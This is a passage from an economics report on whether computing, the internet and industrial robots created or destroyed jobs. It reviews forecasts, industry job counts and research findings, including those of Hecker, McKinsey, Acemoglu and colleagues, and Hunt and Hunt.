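Richard Rogerson, another economist who commented on the study, had a more basic objection to those gains. The method cannot fully separate the effects of productivity from those of other forces, such as growing trade, that may have moved with it and affected each country differently. The method also leaves out how many people want to work, which strongly affects total employment in the long run. Rogerson described a standard economic model in which productivity growth moves people between industries without changing total employment.

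The estimate for higher incomes is especially open to this objection. Autor and Salomons found that 1 percent more growth in the rest of the economy goes with about 0.6 percent more employment in an industry. But having more people in work also raises a country's output, which may explain part of this link. The total of 18 percent is therefore much less certain than the finding that employment falls where productivity grows fastest, which held up in most of their checks.

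A 2025 re-estimate by Lakkineni, in *Innovations and Work*, covered 12 of the countries and 27 industries from 1995 to 2020. Lakkineni allowed seven years for productivity growth to take effect and again found that industries with faster productivity growth lost jobs. Industries that bought from them still appeared to gain jobs, but the estimate was less than a third of the earlier one and no longer statistically significant. The effect of higher incomes on jobs was positive with the original method but disappeared when Lakkineni controlled for each country's business cycle and yearly conditions. Lakkineni still reported a small net gain in jobs, but it rests on estimates that could be due to chance. Labour's share fell about as much as in the original study.

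Lakkineni suggests that newer technologies may create fewer jobs than older ones. The re-estimate can't establish this, because it changed the method, the countries and the period all at once. It shows that the large gain in the original study depends on choices that economists reasonably disagree about.

### New kinds of work

Lower prices and higher incomes create more of the work that people already do. In their earlier work, as Lakkineni summarises it, Acemoglu and Restrepo argued that these effects usually don't make up for the tasks lost to machines. They argued that workers' share of income stayed fairly stable during earlier waves of automation because new tasks were created in which people had the advantage. New tasks may not appear as fast as machines take over old ones, and if they don't, workers' share of income falls.

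In *New Frontiers* (2024), Autor, Caroline Chin, Salomons and Bryan Seegmiller measured new work using the index of job titles with which the US Census Bureau classifies the occupations people report. They found new titles by comparing successive editions of the index, then linked those titles to census data on workers. They estimated that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 did kinds of work added to the index since 1940.

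This is a gross figure, since most of these people would have had some job anyway. Some new job titles also have little to do with technology. "Sommelier", for example, entered the index because more people could afford good restaurants and wine.

The economists compared the text of patents with descriptions of occupations. They treated a patent as augmenting an occupation if it resembled what the occupation produces, and as automating it if it resembled the tasks its workers do. New job titles appeared faster in occupations with more augmenting patents and in those with growing demand, and more slowly where automating patents were common. The two kinds of patent often affected the same occupations, so one technology can remove tasks from a job and add others to it.

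The index covers the whole economy, so the 60 percent includes new work among both makers and users of technology. An "artificial intelligence specialist" may work for either. A "wind turbine technician" maintains other people's machines, and a "pediatric vascular surgeon" works in a hospital that uses new instruments.

Between 1940 and 1980, much new work was in middle-paid factory and office occupations. Since 1980 it has been mainly in well-paid professions and, to a lesser extent, in low-paid services. The economists also found that automating inventions have reduced demand for workers more since 1980 than before, while augmenting inventions have raised it no more than before.

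## Where did the jobs from computing appear?

Few of the American jobs linked to computing are in the factories that build computers. Software and computer services employ many more people. The industries that use computers may have gained the most jobs, although economists disagree about how many of those jobs computing caused.

### The forecast of 1983

In the early 1980s many American states and some large cities set up task forces to attract high-technology employers. *High technology today and tomorrow* (1983), by Riche, Hecker and Burgan, economists at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, estimated how many jobs such employers were likely to provide, which its subtitle called "a small slice of the employment pie".

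Nobody agreed on which industries were high technology, so the study used three definitions. The narrowest covered six industries that spent at least 6.2 percent of their sales on research, twice the average: drugs, computers and office machines, communication equipment, electronic components, aircraft, and missiles and spacecraft. The broadest covered 48 industries in which scientists, engineers, technicians and computer specialists made up at least 5.1 percent of the staff, one and a half times the average. It included car makers, cement works and machinery wholesalers. A middle list of 28 industries was based on both research spending and technical staff, and added computer services and research laboratories.

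| Definition | Jobs in 1982 | Share of new US jobs, 1972–82 | Forecast share of new jobs, 1982–95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 industries | 2.5 million | 4.7 percent | 3 to 4 percent |
| 28 industries | 5.7 million | 7.9 percent | 8 to 9 percent |
| 48 industries | 12.3 million | 15.3 percent | 16 to 17 percent |

None of these lists of industries isolates computing, and the narrowest leaves out software. But even the industries on the broadest list provided fewer than one in six new jobs. Employment in the six research-heavy industries grew twice as fast as total employment between 1972 and 1982, but they started with only 2.4 percent of all jobs. Their share of job growth was higher in some places, such as Massachusetts, where they provided 18 percent of new jobs between 1975 and 1982.

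Riche and colleagues advised displaced workers "not to limit their search to high tech industries only". They also doubted that the fastest-growing of these industries would suit the people losing work. In steel and car making, more than three-quarters of employees were blue-collar, compared with a third in computer and office machine making and 3 percent in computer services. Electronic component factories were a closer match, at 61 percent.

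The forecast was accurate about total employment but too optimistic about high technology. It projected total US employment of 115 to 121 million in 1995, and the actual figure was 119 million in 1996. It also projected 16.3 to 16.9 million jobs in the 48 industries, but *High-technology employment* (Hecker 1999), a follow-up by one of the original economists, found 13.3 million in 1996. By these figures, the industries on the broadest list accounted for about 1 million of the nearly 27 million jobs added since 1982, or less than 4 percent. The comparison is rough because the official industry codes changed in 1987, but that change is unlikely to explain a gap of three million jobs.

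Cuts in military spending explain part of the shortfall. Aerospace, navigation equipment and weapons makers lost 521,000 jobs between 1986 and 1996, but those losses are little evidence of how computing affected employment.

### Makers, suppliers and software firms, 1986 to 1996

Hecker also estimated how many jobs high-technology industries supported among their suppliers. He used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and followed the purchases back through the suppliers' own suppliers.

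| | Jobs in 1986 | Jobs in 1996 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer and office equipment makers | 469,000 | 363,000 | −106,000 |
| Electronic component makers | 610,000 | 610,000 | 0 |
| Software, programming and data processing | 588,000 | 1,208,000 | +620,000 |
| Suppliers to all high-technology industries | 4,004,000 | 4,856,000 | +852,000 |
| All US employees outside farming | 98.7 million | 118.7 million | +20.0 million |

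Purchases by the makers of computers and components accounted for 57 percent of the job growth among suppliers, or about 490,000 jobs. Together with the other changes, these jobs bring the gain for the whole computing chain to about 1 million, or 5 percent of all the jobs the country added. Nearly two-thirds of that gain came from software and services.

The supplier figure probably overstates the gain. The biggest suppliers included wholesalers, business services and temporary staffing agencies, and the number of agency jobs supported by high-technology firms rose from 73,000 to 238,000. Some agency workers may have done work that the firms' own employees used to do, in which case those jobs moved from makers to suppliers without adding to the total.

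Demand from households also helped software and retailing more than it helped manufacturing. According to *Job creation and the emerging home computer market* (Freeman, 1996), the spread of home computers had generated more than 150,000 jobs in sales and software since 1988, including 58,000 in 1995.

The other 95 percent of new jobs were outside the computing chain, and most of them would probably have appeared without computers.

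### Why so few people build computers

American employment in computer making peaked long before most households had a computer. The official counts up to 1996 include office machines such as pencil sharpeners, so they slightly exaggerate the fall since then. The 2026 figure comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Computer and Peripheral Equipment Manufacturing*.

| Year | Jobs in US computer making |
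|---|---|
| 1972 | 260,000 |
| 1982 | 490,000 |
| 1986 | 469,000 |
| 1996 | 363,000 |
| May 2026 | 100,700 |

Employment also fell in the wider group of factories that make computers, chips, communication equipment and instruments. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees* shows 1.80 million people in this group in 2000 and 1.31 million in 2005. Hecker had expected a much smaller decline, with projections for the group's main industries that add up to about 1.7 million jobs in 2006.

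Computer and electronic product manufacturing had 1.02 million employees in 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Full-time and part-time employees*, well below the 1.7 million software developers then working across the economy. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counts employees slightly differently, gives 998,500 for August 2026 in *All Employees, Computer and Electronic Product Manufacturing*. Employment has begun to rise again, with a gain of 7,000 in October 2026, according to the BLS. Chip and component makers, the main suppliers, had 365,200 employees in December 2025, according to the BLS' *All Employees, Semiconductor and Other Electronic Component Manufacturing*, more than three times as many as the computer makers.

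According to Hecker's figures, the output of US computer and office equipment makers rose from $26 billion to $159 billion between 1986 and 1996, after adjustment for price changes, while their workforce shrank by 23 percent. Output per worker therefore rose almost eightfold. At 1986 productivity, producing the 1996 output would have taken 2.9 million people. A country can lose computer manufacturing jobs because factories need fewer people for the same output or because production moves abroad, but a move abroad should also reduce domestic output.

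That number can mislead for two reasons. Statisticians count a faster computer as more output. Much of the increase therefore came from better machines, which don't necessarily take more people to build. Imported parts can also make a factory look more productive than it is. Suppose 100 workers build 1,000 computers a year, and 40 of them make the circuit boards. If the factory starts buying its boards from abroad, the remaining 60 still ship 1,000 computers, so shipments per worker rise by 67 percent although nobody works any faster.

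The two causes of job losses are harder to separate after 2000. By then, computer companies had spread their production across networks of firms in many countries, and the investment slump after the internet boom also cut orders. Employment figures alone do not show how many of the almost 500,000 jobs lost in five years disappeared because of each.

The difference between losing jobs to higher productivity and moving them abroad matters when comparing makers with users. A job removed by higher productivity no longer exists anywhere, but one that moves to a factory in Asia is still a job making computers, so American figures understate how many people build computers worldwide.

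### McKinsey's tally for the computer and the car

The largest estimate of computing's effect on jobs comes from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. *Jobs Lost, Jobs Gained* (2017) estimates that the personal computer created a net 15.8 million jobs in the United States. Its comparable estimate for the car is 6.9 million.

| | Personal computer | Car |
|---|---|---|
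| Producing industry | 151,000 (1 percent) | 671,000 (10 percent) |
| Supplier industries | 524,000 (3 percent) | 2 million (29 percent) |
| Enabled and using industries | 15.1 million (96 percent) | 4.2 million (61 percent) |
| Net gain | 15.8 million | 6.9 million |

On this count, car makers and their suppliers provided 39 percent of the jobs that came with the car, while computer makers and their suppliers provided only 4 percent of those that came with the computer. The 15.1 million jobs in the last group include 2.9 million in software and services and 12.2 million in industries that use computers. Counting software and services as part of computer making narrows the gap, raising the share of makers and suppliers from 4 to 23 percent and leaving 77 percent in the industries that use computers.

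Moving production abroad does not change the result much either. American computer and electronics factories lost about 800,000 jobs between 1998 and 2024. Even if all of those jobs moved abroad and counted as created by the computer, makers and suppliers, excluding software, would have about 1.5 million jobs, or 9 percent of the new total. Factories abroad may have employed more people for the same output, but they would have needed many times as many workers as the American factories to match the 12.2 million.

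The 12.2 million figure is the weak point, because McKinsey did not estimate how many of those jobs would exist without the computer. It credited the computer with 3.2 million customer service jobs and 1.5 million jobs for stock clerks, who keep track of goods in shops and warehouses, and many of these would presumably exist anyway.

Leaving out both occupations lowers the using industries' gain to 7.5 million jobs, still about twice the 3.6 million in computer making, its suppliers, software and services. The two gains would be equal only if about 70 percent of the jobs that McKinsey assigned to using industries would have existed anyway, and the tally can't rule that out.

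The small gain in computer making is also doubtful. In the official series, the industry had fewer employees in 2026 than in 1972, and fewer in 1996 than in 1982. A gain of 151,000 presumably requires counting jobs making personal computers as new without subtracting the jobs lost in making older computers and office machines.

### Did the industries that bought computers gain jobs?

A better test compares industries that bought many computers with industries that bought few. *Return of the Solow Paradox?* (Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues, 2014) does this for American manufacturing from 1980 to 2009. The title refers to the economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

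One study ranked 387 industries by the share of their investment that went to computers, then tracked output per worker and employment in each. Industries one standard deviation above the average on this measure gained about 10 percent more output per worker each decade than average ones, but almost all of this difference came from the 28 industries that made computers and electronics. Among the other 359, heavy computer users had only a small advantage in the late 1990s, and it had vanished by 2009.

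Data on computer spending might miss machines with built-in computers. The economists therefore repeated the exercise with surveys from 1988 and 1993 that asked factories about 17 advanced technologies, including computer-controlled cutting machines and robots that pick and place parts. Among the 120 industries covered, all outside computer making, the heavy users did become more productive than the others through the 1990s, but their advantage stopped growing after 1999.

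From the 1990s on, the sales of manufacturing industries that used computers heavily fell relative to those of other manufacturers. Their employment fell even faster, so output per worker rose. The fall in sales was unexpected. If computers cut an industry's costs, it should be able to lower its prices and sell more, which is how the cotton mills gained workers in the nineteenth century. Computers may have saved labour in these industries, but sales didn't grow to make up for the lost jobs.

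Revenue and the quantity sold both fell, and Acemoglu and colleagues found that neither of the two explanations they considered was sufficient. If customers respond little to lower prices, an industry's revenue can fall, but the quantity it sells should not. If price statistics miss improvements in quality, the quantity sold may seem to fall, but revenue should not. Import competition may be part of the answer, because the industries that had computerised most could also have lost customers to foreign producers. Comparing industries by computer use does not rule this out.

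The heavy computer users' relative job losses ran from the early 1990s to the early 2000s and then stopped, so they cannot explain why American jobs grew slowly after 2000. The comparison also covers only manufacturing, so it leaves out services, where McKinsey found most of the job gains.

Spiezia, Polder and Presidente (2016) estimated in *ICTs and Jobs* how investment in information and communication technology changed the demand for labour across the whole economy between 1990 and 2012. Their study, written for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, covered selected members. In most of them, the investment raised total demand for labour until 2007 and reduced it afterwards, but by the study's estimates both effects would disappear in the long run. The researchers found that when computing becomes permanently cheaper, firms need less labour for each unit of output but increase output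 by the same proportion.

Investment in computing reduced demand for labour most in manufacturing. It also reduced demand in business services, finance, information and communication, and the group covering trade, transport and hotels. It raised demand in culture, recreation and other personal services, and to some extent in construction, government and care.

This is hard to reconcile with a gain of 12.2 million jobs in using industries. Many stock clerks, for example, work in trade, where the OECD study found a loss. The two results are not strictly comparable, since the 12.2 million is a count of American jobs linked to the computer and the OECD study estimates the effect of additional investment across several countries. But the OECD study is the better guide to the net effect on employment because it tries to estimate what would have happened with less computing. Computing seems to have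 moved many jobs between industries, while its effect on the total was small or too uncertain to measure.

### Computer work in other industries

Computing also spread through the economy by changing the work people do within their own industries. Outside high-technology industries and their suppliers, Hecker counted 2.2 million scientists, engineers, technicians and computer specialists in 1996, 15 percent more than ten years earlier. About 630,000 worked in government, 180,000 in wholesale trade and 139,000 in education. The total number of jobs grew faster, by 20 percent, so these specialists held a smaller share of all jobs in 1996 than in 1986.

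Gallipoli and Makridis (2018), in *Structural Transformation and the Rise of Information Technology*, used a much wider definition. They scored occupations on 12 measures from O*NET, a survey in which the US Department of Labor asks workers what their jobs involve. The measures include programming, working with computers, analysing data and knowledge of engineering. They classed occupations with above-average scores as IT-intensive.

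By this definition, IT-intensive jobs rose from 34 percent of all jobs in 1970 to 44 percent in 2015, and their share grew within both manufacturing and services. Workers in these jobs earned 48 percent more than others in 1970 and 66 percent more in 2015. This gap widened even though there were many more of these workers, which suggests that demand for suitable people grew faster than the supply.

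The growth in IT-intensive occupations does not measure how many jobs computing created. Gallipoli and Makridis scored each occupation using surveys from 2004 to 2016 and applied the same score to every earlier year. An occupation that relied on computers in 2010 therefore counts as IT-intensive in 1970, before the first personal computer went on sale, and the 34 percent in that year were mostly people in occupations that would later use computers heavily. The rise of ten percentage points means that Americans moved into these occupations. Computing is one of several possible reasons, along with the growth of higher education and the shift from manufacturing to services.

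Counting only scientists, engineers and technicians would be too narrow. They made up 7 percent of the jobs in the study's data, compared with 42 percent for the wider definition. The number of computing jobs in industries that use computing lies somewhere between the counts from these two definitions, depending on how much computer work an occupation must involve to count.

Factories seem to have kept their IT-intensive jobs while cutting others. IT-intensive factory jobs remained a fairly stable share of employment while manufacturing as a whole shrank rapidly. Across American counties between 1980 and 2015, a one-percentage-point rise in the share of IT-intensive jobs was associated with a fall of about 0.35 points in manufacturing's share. Part of that link is arithmetic, since manufacturing's share must fall when other kinds of work grow faster.

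Gallipoli and Makridis also repeated Acemoglu and colleagues' comparison of manufacturing industries, but ranked the industries by their share of IT-intensive workers instead of their spending on computers. They found nearly the opposite, that industries with more IT-intensive workers increased their output over time relative to the others. The link was stronger in services, where it continued after 2000.

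The two rankings overlap only partly, with a correlation of 0.46 (1 would be an exact match). The first measures how much of its investment an industry spends on computers, and the second how many of its workers rely on them. A chemical plant can spend heavily on computerised controls and employ few people, while a consulting firm can employ many analysts with ordinary laptops. The second ranking also shows only that output grew, so it is weak evidence that computers created jobs in the industries that used them, though it does undercut the idea that industries that relied on computing generally shrank.

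## Did the internet create jobs in internet companies or elsewhere?

The industries that built the internet hired quickly in the 1990s, then within two years lost a third of the jobs they had gained. Industries that use the internet employ far more people. The best evidence suggests that fast connections raised employment among graduates, but nobody has a reliable figure for how many jobs the internet added in total.

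### The boom and the bust

The internet's builders include telephone companies, cable makers, software firms and internet service providers. The best record of their boom is Cooke's count of jobs in all IT-producing industries, although it also covers firms that had little to do with the internet. These industries added 1.84 million jobs between 1993 and 2000, then lost 603,000 by 2002, which left them with 4.78 million.

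| Thousands of US jobs | 1993 | 2000 | 2002 | Share of the 1993–2000 gain lost by 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer hardware, including chips | 1,357 | 1,680 | 1,376 | 94 percent |
| Software and computer services | 952 | 2,128 | 1,961 | 14 percent |
| Communications equipment | 283 | 322 | 248 | More than all of it |
| Communications services | 951 | 1,253 | 1,193 | 20 percent |
| All IT-producing industries | 3,544 | 5,382 | 4,779 | 33 percent |

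Even during the boom, these industries provided fewer than one in ten of the 19 million jobs that American private employers added. They employed about 5 percent of private-sector workers in 2000 but accounted for more than a quarter of the private-sector jobs lost over the next two years.

Cooke attributes part of the bust to overbuilding. Communications companies had invested heavily in fibre-optic networks because they expected demand to soar. It did not, and by 2002 they had far more capacity than they needed. Makers of fibre-optic cable cut more than a fifth of their staff in a single year. Programmers had also finished repairing old software that could not handle dates after 1999. As with the machine makers in the earlier example, the work ended once the networks were installed and the software was repaired.

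The 2001 recession and the movement of some programming work abroad also eliminated jobs, and IT producers automated their own work. Sprint PCS, a mobile phone company, replaced human operators with voice-recognition software and cut 11,500 workers.

There were 1.84 million more of these jobs in 2000 than in 1993. By 2002 the gain since 1993 had shrunk to 1.24 million, although more Americans were using the internet. A count taken at the height of an investment boom includes many workers who install the technology but aren't needed for its continued use, and counts of jobs in today's AI boom have the same weakness. Software and computer services kept most of their gain, presumably because customers go on paying for programs and support after the equipment is installed.

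### Where the laid-off workers went

Many of the people who lost jobs at IT companies moved to firms in other industries. Tambe (2012), in *Inter-Industry IT Spillovers After the Dot-Com Bust*, traced these moves using employment histories from an American job site with more than ten million users in 2007. He studied users who gave IT as their occupation and identified those with e-commerce skills, such as web programming.

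The layoffs were heaviest in a few cities. According to press reports at the time, employers in Seattle received a great many applications while those in Philadelphia still could not find enough IT staff. IT-using firms close to the IT companies hired about 20 percent of their e-commerce specialists from IT producers before the crash and about 80 percent after it. The share hardly changed at firms further away.

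The firms that hired these workers seem to have benefited. Between 2001 and 2005, productivity grew faster at IT-using firms near the IT companies than at similar firms elsewhere. Firms that hired more from IT producers were also more likely to mention e-commerce in their annual reports, but no more likely to mention two kinds of business software that did not depend on e-commerce skills. This supports Tambe's view that the workers brought specific knowledge with them.

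Part of the improvement was catching up, since the same group of firms had fallen behind similar firms elsewhere during the boom by about as much as they later gained. The gain from hiring was also modest. In Tambe's main long-run estimate, doubling the IT know-how a firm acquired by hiring workers from IT producers was associated with about 0.6 percent more output after the bust.

Higher productivity doesn't show that these firms employed more people overall. Tambe did not study how the workers' pay changed or how long they were out of work. The job site's users also changed jobs more often than most IT workers. Cooke's figures suggest that many struggled, since unemployment in computer occupations reached 5.2 percent in 2002, then a record high. But *The causes and consequences of sectoral reallocation*, a study of American industries that shrank in the early 2000s, also found that most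 of the displaced workers moved to other sectors.

### Makers and users from 2001 to 2009

A longer period is a fairer test, because the 2002 figures come from a slump and IT producers had also recovered late from the 1990–91 recession before growing faster than other industries. *Information Technology Intensity, Diffusion, and Job Creation* (Mann, 2012) compared industries from 2001 to 2009. The Technology CEO Council, an association of technology company chiefs, partly funded the study.

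Mann ranked 65 industries by the share of their purchases that went to hardware, software and IT services, and classified those with an above-average share as IT-intensive. The study's IT producers, a narrower group than Cooke's, had about 3 percent of American jobs.

| | Jobs at the start of 2001 | Jobs at the end of 2009 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IT producers: hardware | 1.59 million | 0.96 million | −40 percent |
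| IT producers: software and services | 2.19 million | 2.26 million | +3 percent |
| IT-intensive services | 21.39 million | 22.49 million | +5 percent |
| Other services | 74.19 million | 75.27 million | +1.5 percent |
| IT-intensive manufacturing | 6.90 million | 4.53 million | −34 percent |
| Other manufacturing | 7.46 million | 6.21 million | −17 percent |
| All industries, including farming, mining and utilities | 115.04 million | 114.51 million | −0.5 percent |

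The industries that used IT most heavily lost 1.3 million jobs, or 4.5 percent. Among them, services gained 1.1 million jobs, but factories lost 2.4 million. IT producers lost 561,000 jobs. Employment in the manufacturing and service industries that used IT less fell by only 0.2 percent.

These figures don't show that IT caused either the gains or the losses. The IT-intensive services include education, law and finance, which might have grown anyway. The IT-intensive factories include car and machinery makers, which suffer badly in recessions, and the period ends in one. Still, the split is consistent with Acemoglu and colleagues' finding that factories with heavy computer spending lost jobs relative to others.

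Mann also emphasised IT-intensive service workplaces with fewer than 100 employees. They had about 5 percent of all jobs but accounted for 13 to 68 percent of the country's net job growth in the years when employment rose. Their share reached 68 percent in 2007–08 because the whole economy added only 350,000 jobs, while these workplaces added 239,000. In 2005–06 they added more than twice as many, but their share was 15 percent.

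### Industries that did not exist in 2000

The internet also created new industries, such as online auctions and video streaming, but few people worked in them. Berger and Frey estimated in *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century* (2015) that about 0.5 percent of American workers in 2010 were in industries that new technology had created since 2000.

Like *New Frontiers*, which tracked new job titles, Berger and Frey compared editions of a US Census Bureau index. They used the 2000 and 2010 lists of about 22,000 industry titles and found 283 titles that were only in the 2010 list. They removed 212 that did not reflect new technology, including renamed industries, government departments, individual companies such as eBay, and yam farming. More than 70 percent of the remaining 71 titles involved digital technology, and the others included wind farms.

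Survey data on 1.2 million workers recorded only broader industries, so Berger and Frey assumed that workers were spread evenly across the industry titles within each one. For example, about two-thirds of the titles under electronic auctions were new, so they counted two-thirds of its workers as working in a new industry. In an earlier version of the study, *Industrial Renewal in the 21st Century*, Berger and Frey (2014) said the 0.5 percent estimate was probably too high because new lines of business usually start small.

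Even in San Jose, in Silicon Valley, where the share was highest, only 1.8 percent of workers were in industries that did not exist in 2000. Workers in these new industries had more education than average and earned more than twice the median wage, so few of the jobs would have suited someone who had lost routine office work.

The estimate is a poor measure of all the jobs the internet created because it leaves out internet industries already in the 2000 index and new jobs in old industries, such as running a bank's website. The far higher share in *New Frontiers* covers a longer period and includes new work inside existing industries.

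### What happened when broadband arrived

A better way to measure the internet's effect on jobs is to compare places that got fast connections at different times. Norway's government wanted every household to have affordable broadband but had only enough money to extend the network in stages. *The Skill Complementarity of Broadband Internet* (Akerman, Gaarder and Mogstad, 2015) compares Norway's 428 municipalities from 2001 to 2007, as broadband reached them at different times. Cities tended to get it earlier until 2002, but otherwise the timing was unrelated to local industries or to earlier growth in jobs and wages, so later differences in employment probably came from broadband.

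The table shows the estimated effect of going from no broadband in a municipality to broadband for every household.

| Education | Change in employment rate | Change in hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| College or university degree | +2.3 percentage points | +2.0 percent |
| High school only | +0.4 points, not significant | −0.8 percent, not significant |
| Less than high school | −0.4 points, not significant | −1.1 percent |

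About three in ten adults had a degree, so this amounts to a rise of roughly 0.7 percentage points in the employment rate of all adults. The economists found little sign that telephone companies and IT consultancies, which expanded with the network, could explain the results. The effects seem to have come from firms that used broadband. The evidence suggests that broadband helped graduates with analysis and problem-solving and replaced some of the routine work of people with less education.

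The firms also kept much of the benefit. A rise of ten percentage points in broadband availability was associated with about 0.4 percent more output from the same workers and equipment, but graduates received only about a fifth of their extra productivity as higher pay. The study compares municipalities, so it could miss jobs that connected firms won from competitors in other parts of the country.

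Hjort and Poulsen reported much larger gains in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa* (2017). They studied 12 African countries that undersea cables reached in the late 2000s and early 2010s, and compared places on the overland cable network with places off it, before and after the undersea cables arrived. The chance of having a job rose by 6.9 percent in one group of countries, 13.2 percent in another and 3.1 percent in South Africa. Most of the growth was in skilled occupations, although people with only primary schooling also gained. In South Africa more new firms opened, especially in industries such as finance that use the internet heavily.

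These results are now in doubt. Sangnier (2023), in *A (partial) Replication Study of Hjort and Poulsen (2019)*, reproduced most of them from the original files. But Roodman (2024), in *The Arrival of Fast Internet and Employment in Africa*, found that they largely disappeared after reasonable changes to the method, such as mapping the surveyed communities differently. Hjort and Poulsen also counted places as connected only within a zone narrower than the margin of error in nearly all their location data. If the data cannot reliably show who lived there, comparing connected and unconnected places means little. The Norwegian estimates are smaller but much more trustworthy.

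### From shops to warehouses

Online shopping moves work out of shops and into warehouses and delivery vans. In a shop, customers find the goods and carry them home unpaid, but when they order online, a warehouse worker finds and packs the goods and a driver delivers them. Online shopping can therefore create paid jobs even if people buy no more goods. It also removes jobs, since a website takes the payments and one warehouse can replace the stockrooms of many shops.

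Suppose a chain closes shops that employed 100 people, and the online seller that takes over its customers hires 50 warehouse workers, 35 drivers and 5 programmers. That is a net loss of 10 jobs, but it would be a net gain of 10 if deliveries needed 55 drivers. All of the new jobs, including the programmers', are in industries that use the internet. Official figures would show fewer jobs in retailing and more in warehousing and delivery, while a count of jobs that rely on the internet would include the 90 new jobs but miss the 100 that were lost.

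### The count of 28 million internet jobs

The Interactive Advertising Bureau (IAB), a trade association for online advertising, publishes a count of this kind about every four years. The latest is *Measuring the Digital Economy* (Deighton and Kornfeld, 2025). Amazon, Google and Meta helped pay for it, though IAB says neither IAB nor the sponsors influenced the findings.

*US Digital Economy Output Reached 18 Percent of GDP in 2024* (Ostertag 2026) reports that the digital economy supported 28.4 million American jobs. This count includes advertising, content creation, e-commerce, broadband infrastructure, IT, and the manufacture of hardware and software. Because it combines the internet's makers, their suppliers and many of its users, it cannot show which of them created the jobs.

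"Supported" also covers people who work outside internet businesses. IAB (2017) counted 4.1 million people in direct internet employment in 2016, but more than 10 million whose jobs relied on the internet directly or indirectly.

IAB's first count of internet jobs, for 2008, was 3 million, and the total has since grown by about 25 million. But total American payrolls grew by only about 20 million between 2008 and 2024, so the increase can't all be additional jobs. At least some of it must come from existing jobs that moved online, new jobs that replaced old ones, or changes in what the count includes.

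## Did industrial robots create jobs among robot makers?

Industrial robots created jobs for the people who make and install them, but probably at most a quarter as many as they removed from factories. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually a mechanical arm, that does factory work such as welding, painting or moving parts. Firms buy most robots to save labour, so the cost argument should apply, and economists forecast such a shortfall as early as 1983. It is less clear whether robots also created jobs in the industries that use them, and this seems to differ between countries.

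### Hunt and Hunt's forecast for 1990

In the early 1980s, *Newsweek* printed an estimate that making robots would employ 800,000 people by 1990, and the American forecasters Cetron and O'Toole expected as many as 1.5 million robot technicians. Hunt and Hunt (1983), in *Human Resource Implications of Robotics*, pointed out that even the most optimistic people in the industry expected no more than 150,000 robots, so 1.5 million technicians would have meant ten for each robot.

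Their own forecast began with the number of robots. American factories had about 7,000 at the end of 1982, and the companies that made them employed roughly 2,000 people. Hunt and Hunt expected 50,000 to 100,000 robots by 1990 and derived sales for that year of 14,175 to 28,350. They assumed that imports and exports would balance, so American factories would build as many robots as American firms bought. They then estimated jobs in four groups:

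- **Robot making.** Robot makers sold about $90,000 worth of robots per employee at an average price of about $70,000, or 1.3 robots each a year. Allowing for higher productivity, Hunt and Hunt expected 1.6 robots per employee by 1990.
- **Direct suppliers.** Robot makers spent 40 percent of their sales revenue on materials, compared with 57 percent for manufacturers in general. A standard shortcut formula turned these shares into 0.93 supplier jobs for each job in robot making: 0.40 ÷ (1 − 0.57).
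- **Systems engineering.** Engineers have to fit robots into a production line. Hunt and Hunt estimated what firms would spend on this work and divided the part that went to pay by average earnings.
- **Maintenance.** They assumed one technician for every ten robots on each of two shifts.

| | Low estimate for 1990 | High estimate for 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Robot making | 8,700 | 17,400 |
| Direct suppliers | 8,091 | 16,182 |
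| Systems engineering | 5,297 | 10,594 |
| Maintenance at firms that use robots | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| All jobs created | 32,088 | 64,176 |
| Jobs displaced | 100,000 | 200,000 |

The forecast was therefore 32 new jobs for every 100 displaced. Robot makers and their suppliers would provide only 17 of the 32, and almost a third of the new jobs would be in the factories that used the robots.

Even these figures overstate the lasting jobs among robot makers, because Hunt and Hunt expected robot sales to be growing quickly in 1990. If the number of robots had then stayed at 100,000, with a tenth wearing out each year, sales would have dropped to 10,000 a year. Jobs in making, supplying and engineering would have fallen from about 44,000 to 16,000. Including maintenance, there would have been 18 jobs for every 100 displaced.

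More than half of the new jobs were for engineers and technicians. Only 8,500 to 17,000 were blue-collar jobs similar to the ones that robots would remove, so very few displaced workers could expect to do similar work in the robot industry. Hunt and Hunt did not expect many layoffs, since enough people left factory jobs each year to absorb the cuts, but they feared that young and less educated people would find fewer factories hiring.

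The forecast proved too high. The United States had 37,000 robots in 1991 (*U.S. Playing Catch-Up in the Robotics Race*, Los Angeles Times, 1991), a quarter fewer than the low estimate for 1990. The industry's trade association counted 53,000 in late 1994 (*Record robot sales*, WardsAuto, 1995). American robot companies took orders for 6,218 robots in the first nine months of that year, an annual rate of about 8,300, still far below the low forecast for 1990.

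Fewer robots mean fewer jobs created and fewer displaced, so this error barely affects the ratio between them. The assumption about trade matters more. By 1991 the largest seller of robots in the United States, GMFanuc, was importing most of its machinery from Japan. Many of the robot-making jobs were therefore abroad, while the displaced jobs were in American factories.

### How many people make and install robots

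Official statistics group robots with other machinery, so they don't show how many people build robots. Leigh and Kraft made their own count in 2015 for *Emerging Robotic Regions* by searching business directories and a trade association's membership list and checking each firm's website. They found 856 robot-related firms in the United States, which employed roughly 60,000 to 70,000 people, or about 0.05 percent of the country's non-farm jobs.

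Fewer people than this worked on robots, because the count includes everyone at firms that also do other things. Rockwell Automation, which makes many kinds of factory equipment, contributed 18,256 employees, and the aircraft maker Boeing another 5,000.

Few of these people built robots. Integrators, the firms that design and install robot systems for factories, employed about twice as many people as suppliers. Installation is a large part of the business because it adds 40 to 150 percent to the price of a robot. More than half of the suppliers made accessories such as grippers and cables. Nearly all robot makers were headquartered in Europe or Asia, and Leigh and Kraft's figures imply that foreign robot companies employed only about 4,000 people in the United States. Most American robot jobs were therefore in integration, which is an enabled industry.

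Far more people work in plants that use robots. The U.S. Census Bureau's *2018 Data Measures Automation in U.S. Businesses* (2020) gives preliminary estimates that more than 30 percent of workers in transport equipment, primary metals, and plastics and rubber were in such plants. American car makers and their parts suppliers employed about a million people in 2018. If 30 percent of them worked in plants with robots, that one industry had about 300,000 such workers, more than four times Leigh and Kraft's total.

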